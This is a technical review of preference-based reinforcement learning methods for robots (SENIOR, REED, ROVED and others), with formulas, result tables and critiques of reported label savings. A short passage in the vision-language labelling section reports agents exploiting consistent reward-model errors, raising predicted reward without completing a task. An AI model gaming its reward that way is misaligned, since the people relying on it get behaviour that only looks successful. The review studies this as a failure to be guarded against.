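SENIOR, a 2025 method for robot arms, starts from the teacher's difficulty instead of the policy's. A clip in which the gripper hardly moves may score high on uncertainty, but a person can learn little from it and may answer wrongly. Ni and colleagues therefore choose pairs in two steps:

1. The program draws random pairs from the replay buffer and measures how crowded the gripper's positions are within each clip. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement.
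2. It finds the main direction of movement in each clip and sends the pairs with the most different directions to the teacher.

The first step uses the score

m = 1 / (crowding of clip A + crowding of clip B)

where crowding is the estimated density of positions, summed over the clip. Let a clip with a motionless gripper have a crowding of 1 and a sweeping movement 0.1. Two moving clips then score 5, one of each scores 0.9, and two still clips score 0.5. The rule rejects a mixed pair almost as firmly as two still clips, although a person could easily say whether moving was better than doing nothing.

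The second step could mistake two similar movements for opposites. It takes each direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the gripper's positions vary most but not which way the gripper travelled along it. The program scores a pair by the cosine between the two directions and prefers low values. Unless the code fixes the sign of each direction, that sign is arbitrary, and two grippers that both move right can get a cosine of either 1 or −1.

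SENIOR also steers exploration. It adds a bonus to the learned reward that grows with the ratio

g(p) = density of position p in the labelled clips / density of p in the agent's experience

A position with densities of 0.6 and 0.2 gets a ratio of 3, and one with 0.2 and 0.4 gets 0.5. The program rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1, then multiplies them by a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays during training. Ni and colleagues describe this as guiding the agent to unfamiliar states that people prefer. But the labelled clips include rejected ones, so unless the program leaves these out, the bonus also draws the agent to positions that the teacher disliked.

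They tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 labels from a scripted teacher and five runs per method. One version extends PEBBLE and the other extends MRN, the method that corrects the reward through the Q-function. These are the average success rates:

| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
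| SENIOR on PEBBLE | 76% | 86% |
| SENIOR on MRN | 88% | 97% |

The best competitor, MRN with a bonus for states where the reward is uncertain, reached 70%. On locking a door, SENIOR with MRN came close to 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Ni and colleagues base their claim of a fourfold gain in feedback efficiency on such comparisons. SENIOR's large lead is impressive, but Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for its exploration bonus and reported the best result, which favours it over methods without such a setting to tune.

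QPA was no better than PEBBLE on average. It did better on the door lock (90% against 82%) but worse on closing a window (26% against 60%). These results, and QPA's small gains on the arm in Hu and colleagues' own experiments, suggest that recent clips help walking robots more than arms. If an arm hovers near its target in every recent episode, its recent clips are nearly alike.

In the ablation, each half of SENIOR improved on MRN, and the two together worked best. The choice of clips helped most on the door lock task, and exploration helped most on the handle-pressing task. This shows that the chosen clips are informative, but not that people find them easier to judge, because no pair is harder than another for a scripted teacher to label.

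Ni and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a real UR5 arm and made 20 attempts at each of four tasks. SENIOR succeeded in 84% of attempts on average, compared with 49% for QPA and 34% for PEBBLE. They used the best trained policies for each method and collected no labels on the real arm, so these figures reflect how well good policies transfer more than they reflect feedback efficiency.

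### Batches chosen by experimental design

Picking the pairs with the highest scores one by one can fill a session with near-duplicates. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by choosing queries as a batch. Their method describes each trajectory by d known features, such as speed and energy use. It represents a pair by the vector x of differences between the two trajectories' discounted feature totals. A matrix V records what the queries so far have covered:

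V = λI + sum of x xᵀ over the queries

The program repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant of V most, a criterion called *D-optimal design*. Each pick multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. Suppose there are two features, V starts as the identity matrix, and three pairs have differences of (3, 0), (2.9, 0.1) and (0, 2). The program picks (3, 0) first, which multiplies the determinant by 10. After that, (2.9, 0.1) would multiply it by only 1.9, because it is nearly the same comparison, while (0, 2) would multiply it by 5. The program therefore asks about the second feature next.

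The agent explores by picking a reward function at random from those still plausible and training a policy for it. The program collects pairs until their information, measured by the determinant, has grown by a set factor. It then asks about the most useful pairs until they provide as much information as asking about every pair would have. Several people can label the batch at the same time.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than

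√(κ d³ T)

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T. The constant κ is large if the outcomes of some comparisons are nearly certain. κ is about 150 if the largest possible difference in total reward is 5, and about 22,000 if that difference is 10.

The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. PEBBLE uses a neural reward model because such features are usually unavailable. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a reduction in labels, since in the worst case any method with this rate needs a number of labels proportional to T.

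The saving did appear in their experiment, where a simulated cart had to balance a pole. Over ten runs with synthetic labels, the methods did nearly as well as training on the true reward with at most 150 labels, and the version with optimal design used the fewest. Balancing a pole is a much easier task than teaching a Quadruped to walk.

### Planning towards informative behaviour

All the query rules above depend on what the agent happens to have done. *UBP2* plans new behaviour partly for what it could teach. Its agent learns a model of the environment, imagines many sequences of actions and scores each one by

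sum over H steps of γᵗ (reward + λ₁ · reward uncertainty + λ₂ · dynamics uncertainty) + γᴴ (Q-value + λ₃ · Q-value uncertainty)

The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Suppose one plan has a predicted total of 10 with no uncertainty, and another has a predicted total of 9 with a weighted uncertainty of 2. The agent follows the second, which scores 11. Either it finds a better outcome than predicted, or the models learn that there isn't one. The program adjusts the three weights during training. When the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

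To choose queries, UBP2 ranks pairs from the entire replay buffer and favours those with high predicted rewards and high reward-model uncertainty. QPA excludes the older clips in that buffer. The two rules overlap, because UBP2's preference for high predicted reward already removes most early failures. However, it removes the failures that the reward model correctly scores low and keeps those the model overrates, which are the most useful to ask about.

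UBP2's total shortfall is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics and rewards are smooth and the Gaussian process models have reliable error bars. Gaussian processes are a statistical method that attaches an error bar to each prediction. The program instead uses ensembles of neural networks, whose disagreement isn't guaranteed to be a reliable error bar. On Meta-World, UBP2 learned from fewer environment steps on average than methods without a dynamics model, which is a gain in sample efficiency rather than feedback efficiency.

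## REED: a reward model that first learns how the environment moves

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned model of the environment to reduce the number of labels needed. Its method, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), first trains most of the reward model to predict what follows an action. The reward model then needs labels mainly to learn which outcomes are good. Other methods usually learn a model of the environment to reduce interaction with it, as in UBP2's planning or in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*.

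Like SURF, REED uses the unlabelled experience in the replay buffer. SURF's pseudo-labels can be wrong about what the teacher wants, whereas REED's training targets come from next states the agent reached.

### Predicting the next state without labels

The network turns its inputs into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that later layers can use more easily. One encoder embeds the state, another embeds the action, and further layers combine the two into an embedding z of the state-action pair. A single linear layer predicts the embedding of the next state from z. Because a linear layer can do little by itself, z has to contain most of the information needed to predict it.

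Before comparing the prediction with the embedding of the real next state, the program shrinks both to a few numbers, five in the case of Walker. Call the results ŷ and y. Metcalf's team tried two versions of this *temporal consistency* task. The distillation version uses the loss

loss = −cos(ŷ, y)

where the cosine is 1 if ŷ and y point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

An encoder could reach the minimum loss of −1 by giving every state the same embedding, which would make every prediction perfect but the embedding useless. To prevent this *collapse*, the program applies a *stop-gradient* to the target y. The optimiser then treats y as fixed in each update, so it can only move the prediction towards the target. An extra layer on the prediction's side also keeps the two sides from being identical. This often works in practice, although a constant embedding still has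 the lowest possible loss.

The contrastive version makes a constant embedding costly:

loss = −ln [ exp(cos(ŷ, y) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(ŷₖ, y) / τ) ]

The sum runs over predictions ŷₖ for the transitions in a batch, so a low loss requires the right prediction to match y better than the others do. If the embedding is constant, all the cosines are 1, and the loss with 100 candidates is ln 100, or about 4.6. The team set τ to 0.005, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences in cosine. A candidate whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

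On Meta-World, the distillation version often collapsed when the network received positions. The position observations in the buffer were nearly alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The contrastive version was more robust. With camera images, whose average similarity was 0.7, the team saw no collapse in either version.

### How one label informs similar actions

At the start of each feedback session, REED trains the encoders on all transitions in the replay buffer. It then copies them into the reward model, where one more linear layer turns z into a reward. The rest of the session, from choosing queries to relabelling, is the same as in PEBBLE.

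Suppose a Walker leans back and pushes off hard, or stands upright and pushes off lightly, and either way ends up upright and moving forward. A third combination of state and action tips it over. The first two combinations lead to similar next states, so the trained encoders give them similar embeddings, say (0.9, 0.1) for the hard push and (0.8, 0.2) for the light one. The combination that leads to the fall might get (0.1, 0.9).

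The teacher prefers the hard push to the fall. For simplicity, let each clip last one step and let the linear layer start with weights of zero. One update with a learning rate of 1 then changes the weights to

0.5 × [(0.9, 0.1) − (0.1, 0.9)] = (0.4, −0.4)

The reward is now 0.32 for the hard push and −0.32 for the fall. The light push appeared in neither clip, but its reward rises to 0.24. An untrained encoder might have placed the light push at (0.3, 0.7), because its posture and torques differ from those of the hard push. The same label would then have lowered the light push's reward to −0.16.

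The reward model can still overfit to an accidental feature such as Cheetah's raised leg, because the height of the leg is part of the next state.

### When the same effect doesn't mean the same preference

Sharing a label in this way makes sense if people judge actions by their outcomes. Metcalf and colleagues think this is likely because people struggle to judge a single state and action.

But when a robot arm's gripper rests against a closed cupboard door, a light push and a hard push both leave the arm and the door where they are. A person standing next to the robot would prefer the light push, since the hard one strains the motors and may damage the door. Predicting the next state does not require the encoders to distinguish the two pushes.

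Suppose they embed the light push as (0.80, 0.20) and the hard push as (0.81, 0.19). To assign 95% probability to the teacher's preference over 50-step clips, the reward model needs a difference of about 0.06 per step, which requires weights of roughly −3 and 3. With these weights, an unrelated action at (0.70, 0.30) would get 0.6 more reward per step than the light push. So the reward model could learn the preference about the door only by changing other rewards far more than the difference between the two pushes.

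Training on the labels can also adjust the encoders to move the two pushes apart. But in the paper's pseudocode, the program copies in the label-free encoders again at the next session, so the reward model has to relearn the difference. The label-free encoders also don't have to merge the two pushes completely. The embedding z has 256 numbers and the comparison uses only a few, so z may retain a difference that the prediction ignores, although the label-free training doesn't encourage this.

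The experiments can't show how often this matters, because a scripted teacher provided all the labels. Cheetah's true reward, for example, depends only on its forward speed, so the scripted labels are also based on outcomes.

### Results, and the claim of a tenfold saving

Metcalf's team followed the B-Pref experiments, with ten runs per method and disagreement sampling. They used budgets from 50 to 2,000 labels on the walking and running robots and from 2,500 to 20,000 on the robot arm. The scores below are for an error-free teacher. Each score is the ratio of a method's performance to that of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises the score even if the final performance is the same.

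| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (50) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Walker (500) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped (50) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped (500) | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah (50) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah (500) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
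| Button (2,500) | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Button (10,000) | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Sweeping (2,500) | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Sweeping (10,000) | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The paper gives two scores for contrastive REED on Quadruped with 50 labels, 0.31 in the main table and 0.83 in the appendix. The abstract also uses 83%. The main table lists 0.83 for MRN, with the same standard deviation that the appendix gives for REED, so the two entries were probably swapped. Switching them back would raise contrastive REED's average over the ten rows from 0.64 to 0.69 and lower MRN's from 0.57 to 0.52.

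With 50 labels, REED's gains over PEBBLE on the three walking and running robots are about three to five times their standard errors. On the arm, REED does about as well as SURF.

The abstract claims an improvement of an order of magnitude. It compares REED with 50 labels to existing approaches with 500, on Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah. The scores for other budgets make it possible to estimate how many labels PEBBLE would need to match REED:

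| Task | REED with 50 labels | PEBBLE with 500 labels | Labels PEBBLE needs to match REED (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 0.65–0.83 | 0.56 | 650–950 |
| Walker | 0.62–0.66 | 0.74 | 300–370 |
| Cheetah | 0.63–0.70 | 0.86 | 170–200 |

By this measure, the claim holds only on Quadruped. REED needs six or seven times fewer labels than PEBBLE on Walker, and about four times fewer on Cheetah. These reductions are still large, but MRN with 500 labels scored higher than REED with 50 on all three robots. In the abstract's other figures, REED reaches 83% on Quadruped and 66% on Walker, against 38% and 21% for PEBBLE, when both have 50 labels.

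### Whether learning the dynamics explains the gain

REED needs separate encoders for states and actions, whereas PEBBLE feeds both into one network. The team therefore also tested the changed network without training it on the dynamics.

| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | Changed network only | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (250) | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped (500) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
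| Button (2,500) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping (2,500) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the changed network doesn't account for REED's gains. This is convincing for Walker and Quadruped. On button pressing, however, the changed network alone did better than REED at all four budgets. Each difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that learning the dynamics helped on that task. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that the encoders can overfit when the buffer contains many similar transitions, as it does on Meta-World.

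To test whether extra training on the buffer helps even without dynamics, the team trained the encoder to recognise altered copies of the same camera image. Averaged over five budgets, the score on Walker was 0.09 for PEBBLE, 0.20 with altered images and 0.43 to 0.46 with REED. On Quadruped, it was 0.29, 0.50 and 0.64 to 0.66. Learning dynamics therefore improves the score, but on Quadruped training on altered images achieves more than half of the same gain.

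The team also froze some of the learned reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. Agents trained on REED's rewards did better than agents trained on PEBBLE's. On Quadruped, when the reward model had learned from more than 200 labels, the REED agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. REED seems to improve the reward itself, not just how the reward model and the agent develop together.

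### Images and wrong labels

The tenfold claim is better supported with images of 50 by 50 pixels. REED with 50 labels scored 0.18 to 0.28 on Walker and 0.53 to 0.56 on Quadruped, while PEBBLE with 500 scored 0.11 and 0.23. But PEBBLE barely learned to walk from images, so it was a weak baseline. On Cheetah, every method stayed below 0.25. The drawer-opening task gave a more useful result. Contrastive REED reached 0.60 with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE needed 20,000.

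The paper also tests B-Pref's imperfect scripted teachers, including one that gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries. With 50 labels from this teacher, the scores were:

| Task | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Cheetah | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

REED stays ahead when some labels are incorrect, but its lead on Walker is only about half as large as with an error-free teacher, and its lead on Quadruped nearly disappears. These results don't support Metcalf and colleagues' claim that REED's benefits are especially pronounced with incorrect labels. Learning the dynamics doesn't help identify which labels are wrong, and the shared embeddings spread the effect of a wrong label just as they do that of a correct one.

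### Later uses of the idea

No independent re-run of REED seems to have appeared, but later methods also use dynamics to learn rewards. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, use them to decide which steps of a clip deserve credit for a label. They train a transformer, a network that weights its inputs by relevance, to predict the next state from the steps before it. These attention weights then divide the clip's predicted total reward among its steps:

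target reward at step t = attention weight of step t × S(A)

If the total is 10 and one step has a weight of 0.3, that step's target is 3, whereas an even split over 50 steps would give it 0.2. An additional loss pulls the predicted rewards towards these targets.

This assumes that people base their judgement on the steps that best predict what happens next. That is plausible when a stumble leads to a fall, but not when a gripper briefly scratches a table and moves on. Verma and Metcalf report recovering 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on the Control Suite than earlier methods. They compared their method with PEBBLE, SURF, MRN and exploration by reward uncertainty, but not with REED.

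Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, go further and do without a separate reward model. Their offline method, FB-PbRL, first learns from unlabelled recordings which states and actions tend to follow over the long run, not just at the next step. This also gives it a family of policies, one for each task vector z of up to a few hundred numbers. The labels then only have to find the right z:

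P(A ≻ B) = exp(z · b(A)) / (exp(z · b(A)) + exp(z · b(B)))

Here b(A) is the average embedding of the steps in clip A. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in the embedding. With the embedding fixed, the loss is convex in z, so it has no poor local minima.

Yang and colleagues report better results than other offline methods, often with far fewer labels. However, they found that the best z could lie far from the embeddings of the labelled clips, because the label-free training had no information about the task. They therefore used the labels to adjust the embeddings as well.

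## ROVED: comparisons from a vision-language model, with an oracle for selected ones

REED learns how the environment moves without labels, but it can learn what the task is only from the teacher. A *vision-language model*, which has learned from images paired with text, can also provide information about the task. Given a one-sentence description of the task, it estimates which of two clips fits better. Unlike SURF's pseudo-labels, these labels contain information from outside the reward model, but they are often wrong. ROVED, a 2026 extension of PEBBLE, uses them for most pairs and sends selected pairs to an *oracle*, its name for a more reliable teacher.

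### Turning a description into labels

The fastest labellers are embedding models such as CLIP. One encoder turns the description into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an image. Training on captioned images brings matching texts and images close together, so the cosine between the two embeddings measures how well a frame fits the description:

score of a frame = cos(embedding of the description, embedding of the frame)

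The program adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. If the frames of two 50-step clips average 0.26 and 0.25, the totals are 13.0 and 12.5, and the first clip gets the label (1, 0). The label would be the same if the totals differed by only 0.0001.

Large generative models such as Gemini can compare images directly. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the teacher in PEBBLE with one of these models. It prompts the model to compare two single images in writing, then to turn that text into a label. On six of seven tasks, the agents did at least as well as agents trained with labels from the true reward. Prompting for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well than prompting for a comparison. On a drawer task, the reward model trained on such scores predicted zero throughout, probably because most of the scores were zero.

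### Where such labels go wrong

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of ROVED, plots an embedding model's score while an expert policy opens a door. The score should have risen steadily, but it was noisy and only partly followed the door's progress. Adding up frame scores also ignores their order, so a clip of a door opening gets the same total when played backwards. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, CLIP scores were good enough only for balancing a pole on a cart, although *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports higher results for CLIP in a re-run.

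Wang and colleagues found that generative models make more mistakes when two images show similar progress. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) measured the accuracy of several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, while GPT-4.1-nano did worse on most of them.

Consistent errors are more harmful than random ones because the agent can learn to exploit them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model supplied the reward for training a robot arm to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that this was the main way in which general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as reward models. In one such error, reported in *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a perfect score to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly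 placing it there. These experiments used scores, but a comparison would also be wrong if the model judged the monkey to be in place.

The results are better for whole attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select and filter them, but scores during an attempt tended to follow progress through the recording more than the state of the task. No evaluator signalled when the camera view didn't show whether the robot had succeeded.

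### How ROVED divides the pairs

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, add ROVED's two-source labelling to PEBBLE:

1. After 6,000 steps of exploration, the oracle answers 250 queries, which train both the reward model and the embedding model.
2. Every 3,000 steps, the program draws 128 new pairs of 50-step clips, and the embedding model labels them.
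3. The program compares the embedding model's labels with the reward model's predictions and sorts the pairs into clean, flipped and uncertain ones.
4. The oracle answers up to 32 of the uncertain pairs.
5. The reward model trains on all three groups, and the embedding model trains on the oracle's answers.

The sorting uses the KL divergence between the embedding model's label and the reward model's prediction. For a label without a tie, this is

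D = −ln P(the clip that the embedding model chose)

where P comes from the reward model. The lower threshold rests on a short argument. Suppose the reward model's loss on a correct label is at most ρ. It then gives the right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a wrong answer gets at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its divergence is at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

The program estimates ρ from the largest loss among the pairs it last accepted. It adds a margin of β standard deviations of D to the lower threshold, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so it accepts more doubtful labels early on. With ρ = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower threshold falls from 3.2 to 2.2. The upper threshold is always 3 ln 10, or about 6.9.

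| Reward model's probability for the embedding model's choice | D | Treatment late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | Clean: keep the label |
| 0.50 | 0.7 | Clean: keep the label |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | Uncertain: the oracle may decide |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Flipped: reverse the label |

PEBBLE's entropy sampling would send the pair in the second row to the teacher. ROVED instead sends a pair to the oracle when the reward model and the embedding model clearly disagree, unless the disagreement is extreme, in which case it uses the reward model's label. If both models make the same mistake, the pair counts as clean and never reaches the oracle. This can easily happen, because the reward model has learned mostly from the embedding model's labels.

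### What the oracle's answers teach the embedding model

The oracle's answers also improve the vision-language model's labels. The embedding model, LIV by default, stays frozen, but Ghosh and colleagues add a small trainable network after each encoder. They train these networks on the oracle's answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the frame scores as rewards. They also train them to predict which action the robot took between two consecutive images. This second task needs no labels and, like REED's training, trains the networks on the robot's movements.

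After this training, the scores on five expert runs followed the task's progress more closely. Without it, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell. The same happened when the networks learned from the oracle but not from the actions, probably because the oracle's early answers were about behaviour the agent no longer showed.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested sending random pairs to the oracle instead of uncertain ones. The agent did worse than with the full method, but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. Part of ROVED's gain therefore comes from the vision-language model's labels. But in *Preference VLM*, training on filtered labels from the embedding model without any human answers brought no significant improvement.

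### How many oracle labels ROVED saves

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. With the same number of oracle labels, it did better than PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. Using an embedding model (LIV or DecisionNCE) directly as the reward failed. They didn't compare ROVED with STAR, QPA or REED.

They report that ROVED matches PEBBLE with 50% fewer oracle labels on most tasks and up to 80% fewer on harder ones. They had tried PEBBLE with 1,000 to 30,000 labels to set the budgets, but the comparison shows only two PEBBLE budgets per task. If the smaller one was too small to match ROVED, the number PEBBLE really needs lies somewhere between the two. Ghosh and colleagues' project page lists the budgets for four tasks:

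| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE, smaller budget | PEBBLE, larger budget | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button pressing | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 25–63% |
| Door closing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0–50% |
| Window closing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0–50% |
| Drawer opening | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 67–80% |

The reported savings are the upper ends of these ranges, though ROVED could save more where it outperforms PEBBLE trained with the larger budget. According to the project page, PEBBLE's policies trained with the smaller budgets also succeeded, but they closed the door inefficiently or needed several attempts at the button and the window. The saving on the drawer is the most convincing because even the lower end of its range is large.

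An embedding model adapted to one task can also help with another. With a model adapted to opening a door, ROVED needed 2,500 oracle labels to learn to open a drawer as well as PEBBLE did with 25,000. This 90% reduction excludes the labels used for the door task, which is fair only if the robot had to learn that task anyway.

The paper defines the oracle as a person or a large vision-language model but doesn't specify which answered in the main experiments. The oracle there was almost certainly a scripted teacher, because at three to five seconds per answer, 25,000 labels would take a person 21 to 35 hours, and PEBBLE needed five such runs for the drawer task alone. *Preference VLM* refers to human feedback throughout but doesn't describe any annotators either.

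In a separate test on a few tasks, Gemini-Pro-1.5 was the oracle and compared single images, as in RL-VLM-F. ROVED matched or outperformed RL-VLM-F with 10,000 queries instead of 20,000.

### Rankings instead of pairs

A generative model can also rank several images in one call. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a study from August 2026, tests whether ranking produces a better reward than comparing pairs. It fits the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which calculates the probability of a ranking by multiplying the probabilities of choosing the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on.

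Suppose the reward model gives images A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the label is A ≻ B ≻ C. The probability of choosing A first is exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1 + exp 0) = 0.665. The probability of then choosing B over C is exp 1 / (exp 1 + exp 0) = 0.731. The ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, and the loss is −ln 0.486 = 0.72.

The alternative is to split the ranking into three pairs and add up their Bradley–Terry losses. The two losses treat mistakes differently:

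| Predicted rewards of A, B, C | Mistake | Plackett–Luce loss | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | none | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 0 | A and B swapped | 1.53 | 1.75 |
| 2, 0, 1 | B and C swapped | 1.72 | 1.75 |

Pairwise comparisons penalise both swaps equally, while Plackett–Luce penalises a swap at the bottom more, because the better of the two remaining images has only one competitor and should have been easier to choose.

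In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled four groups of random images after every 500 steps. All agents trained for 100,000 steps, with five runs per method. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last row shows the study's reference agent, which most likely trained on the benchmark's reward.

| Method | Drawer opening | Door closing | Button pressing | Average | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
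| Plackett–Luce, 3 images | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 | 728 |
| Plackett–Luce, 4 images | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 | 728 |
| Plackett–Luce, 5 images | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 | 728 |
| Rankings split into pairs, 3 images | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 | 728 |
| Rankings split into pairs, 4 images | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 | 728 |
| Rankings split into pairs, 5 images | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 | 728 |
| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 | 728 |
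| RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 | 1,456 |
| Reference agent | 86 | 100 | 88 | 91 | – |

Rankings brought no clear gain. A ranking of four images implies six pairs, so those runs had six times as many training pairs as the single-pair runs, yet the average success rate rose by only 3 to 5 points. Standard errors on individual tasks were as high as 22 points. The only difference between Plackett–Luce and split rankings that looked significant was on the button task with five images (p = 0.045), and it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.405). The study emphasises that on every task at least one ranking size was competitive, but choosing the best of three noisy results after the fact favours Plackett–Luce.

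The choice of images may matter more. With Plackett–Luce and a single ranking of three images per round (182 calls in total), the drawer was opened in 49% of attempts. In a smaller test with three runs, the success rate was 27% with random images and 93% with images from different stages of the task. Images from different stages are easier to rank, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about similar pairs.

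The experiments also needed human help that the label counts don't include. The team tried several camera positions, made the robot transparent and told the model what to look at. For the button task, they explained in the prompt that a shorter exposed shaft was always better. Even so, the team found that the models struggled with grasping tasks.

### What a budget means with two sources of labels

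A label budget normally counts answers from one teacher. With two sources, a fuller measure would be

cost = oracle labels × cost of each + model labels × cost of each + set-up

Ghosh and colleagues estimate that a query to a large vision-language model takes about 5 seconds, roughly as long as a person needs, while the embedding model takes less than 0.009 seconds. On the drawer task, ROVED trains on up to 30,000 labels, 5,000 of them from the oracle. A person taking three to five seconds per label would need four to seven hours for those 5,000, while the embedding model would need less than four minutes for the other 25,000. Counting only oracle labels is therefore reasonable for ROVED. It would be misleading if a large model supplied the other labels, because 25,000 queries at 5 seconds each would take 35 hours of computation and cost a considerable amount, even if many of them ran in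 parallel.

The two kinds of label also differ in how much information they contain. If a model picks the right clip 70% of the time and its errors are random, each label carries at most 0.12 bits, so it takes about eight to match one reliable answer. Eight labels are still quick to get at 0.009 seconds each. But if the model always mistakes hovering for placing, more labels only reinforce the error.

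Another risk is that the reward follows the task description instead of what the person wants. This can help when the alternative is a badly written reward. Wang and colleagues described one task as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole", and their agent did better than one trained on labels from the benchmark's reward. They suspect the other agent did worse because the benchmark also rewards grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into the hole.

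A description can also leave out something important. Suppose a person wants a robot to open a door gently but writes only "open a door". The embedding model ranks a clip in which the robot flings the door open above one in which it is still easing it open, because more frames show an open door. If the reward model has learned the same ranking, ROVED accepts the label without asking the person. The person's first 250 answers could prevent this only if they include enough such pairs.

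A scripted oracle can't reveal this problem if its reward also ignores how gently the door opens. One remedy would be to show the person a small random sample of the accepted pairs, which would take a few oracle labels. The share of labels the person reverses would indicate how far the description falls short, and the corrected labels could train both models.

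## How the gains hold up in re-runs, with wrong labels and with people

The table compares PEBBLE with eight later methods. The label budgets come from experiments with scripted teachers. PoLiCER relies on the same assumption as QPA and adds resets.

| Method | What it adds | What it assumes | Base method | Labels per run | Runs | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Early exploration, relabelling | Exploration produces clips worth comparing | Soft actor-critic | 400–50,000 | 10 | The authors |
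| STAR | Softer labels, conservative Q-function | The reward model is overconfident, and familiar actions are safer | PEBBLE, with TD3 | 100–4,000 | 5 | Yes, 50 per skill |
| SURF | Guessed labels, cropped clips | Confident guesses are right, and crops keep their label | PEBBLE | 50–10,000 | 5 | None |
| SeqRank | Derived pairs | Preferences are transitive | MRN or PEBBLE | 100–40,000 | 10 | 35 people |
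| LiRE | Ranked list, linear score | Preferences and ties are transitive | Offline learning | 500–1,000 | 6 | One author |
| QPA | Clips from recent episodes | Labels help most on current behaviour | PEBBLE | 100–10,000 | 5 | Two people |
| SENIOR | Clips with clear movement, guided exploration | Such clips are easier to judge | PEBBLE or MRN | 150–1,000 | 5 | None |
| REED | Prediction of the next state | Similar outcomes deserve similar rewards | PEBBLE | 50–20,000 | 10 | None |
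| ROVED | Labels from a vision-language model | The task description covers what the person wants | PEBBLE | 1,000–5,000 on four tasks | 5 | Probably none |

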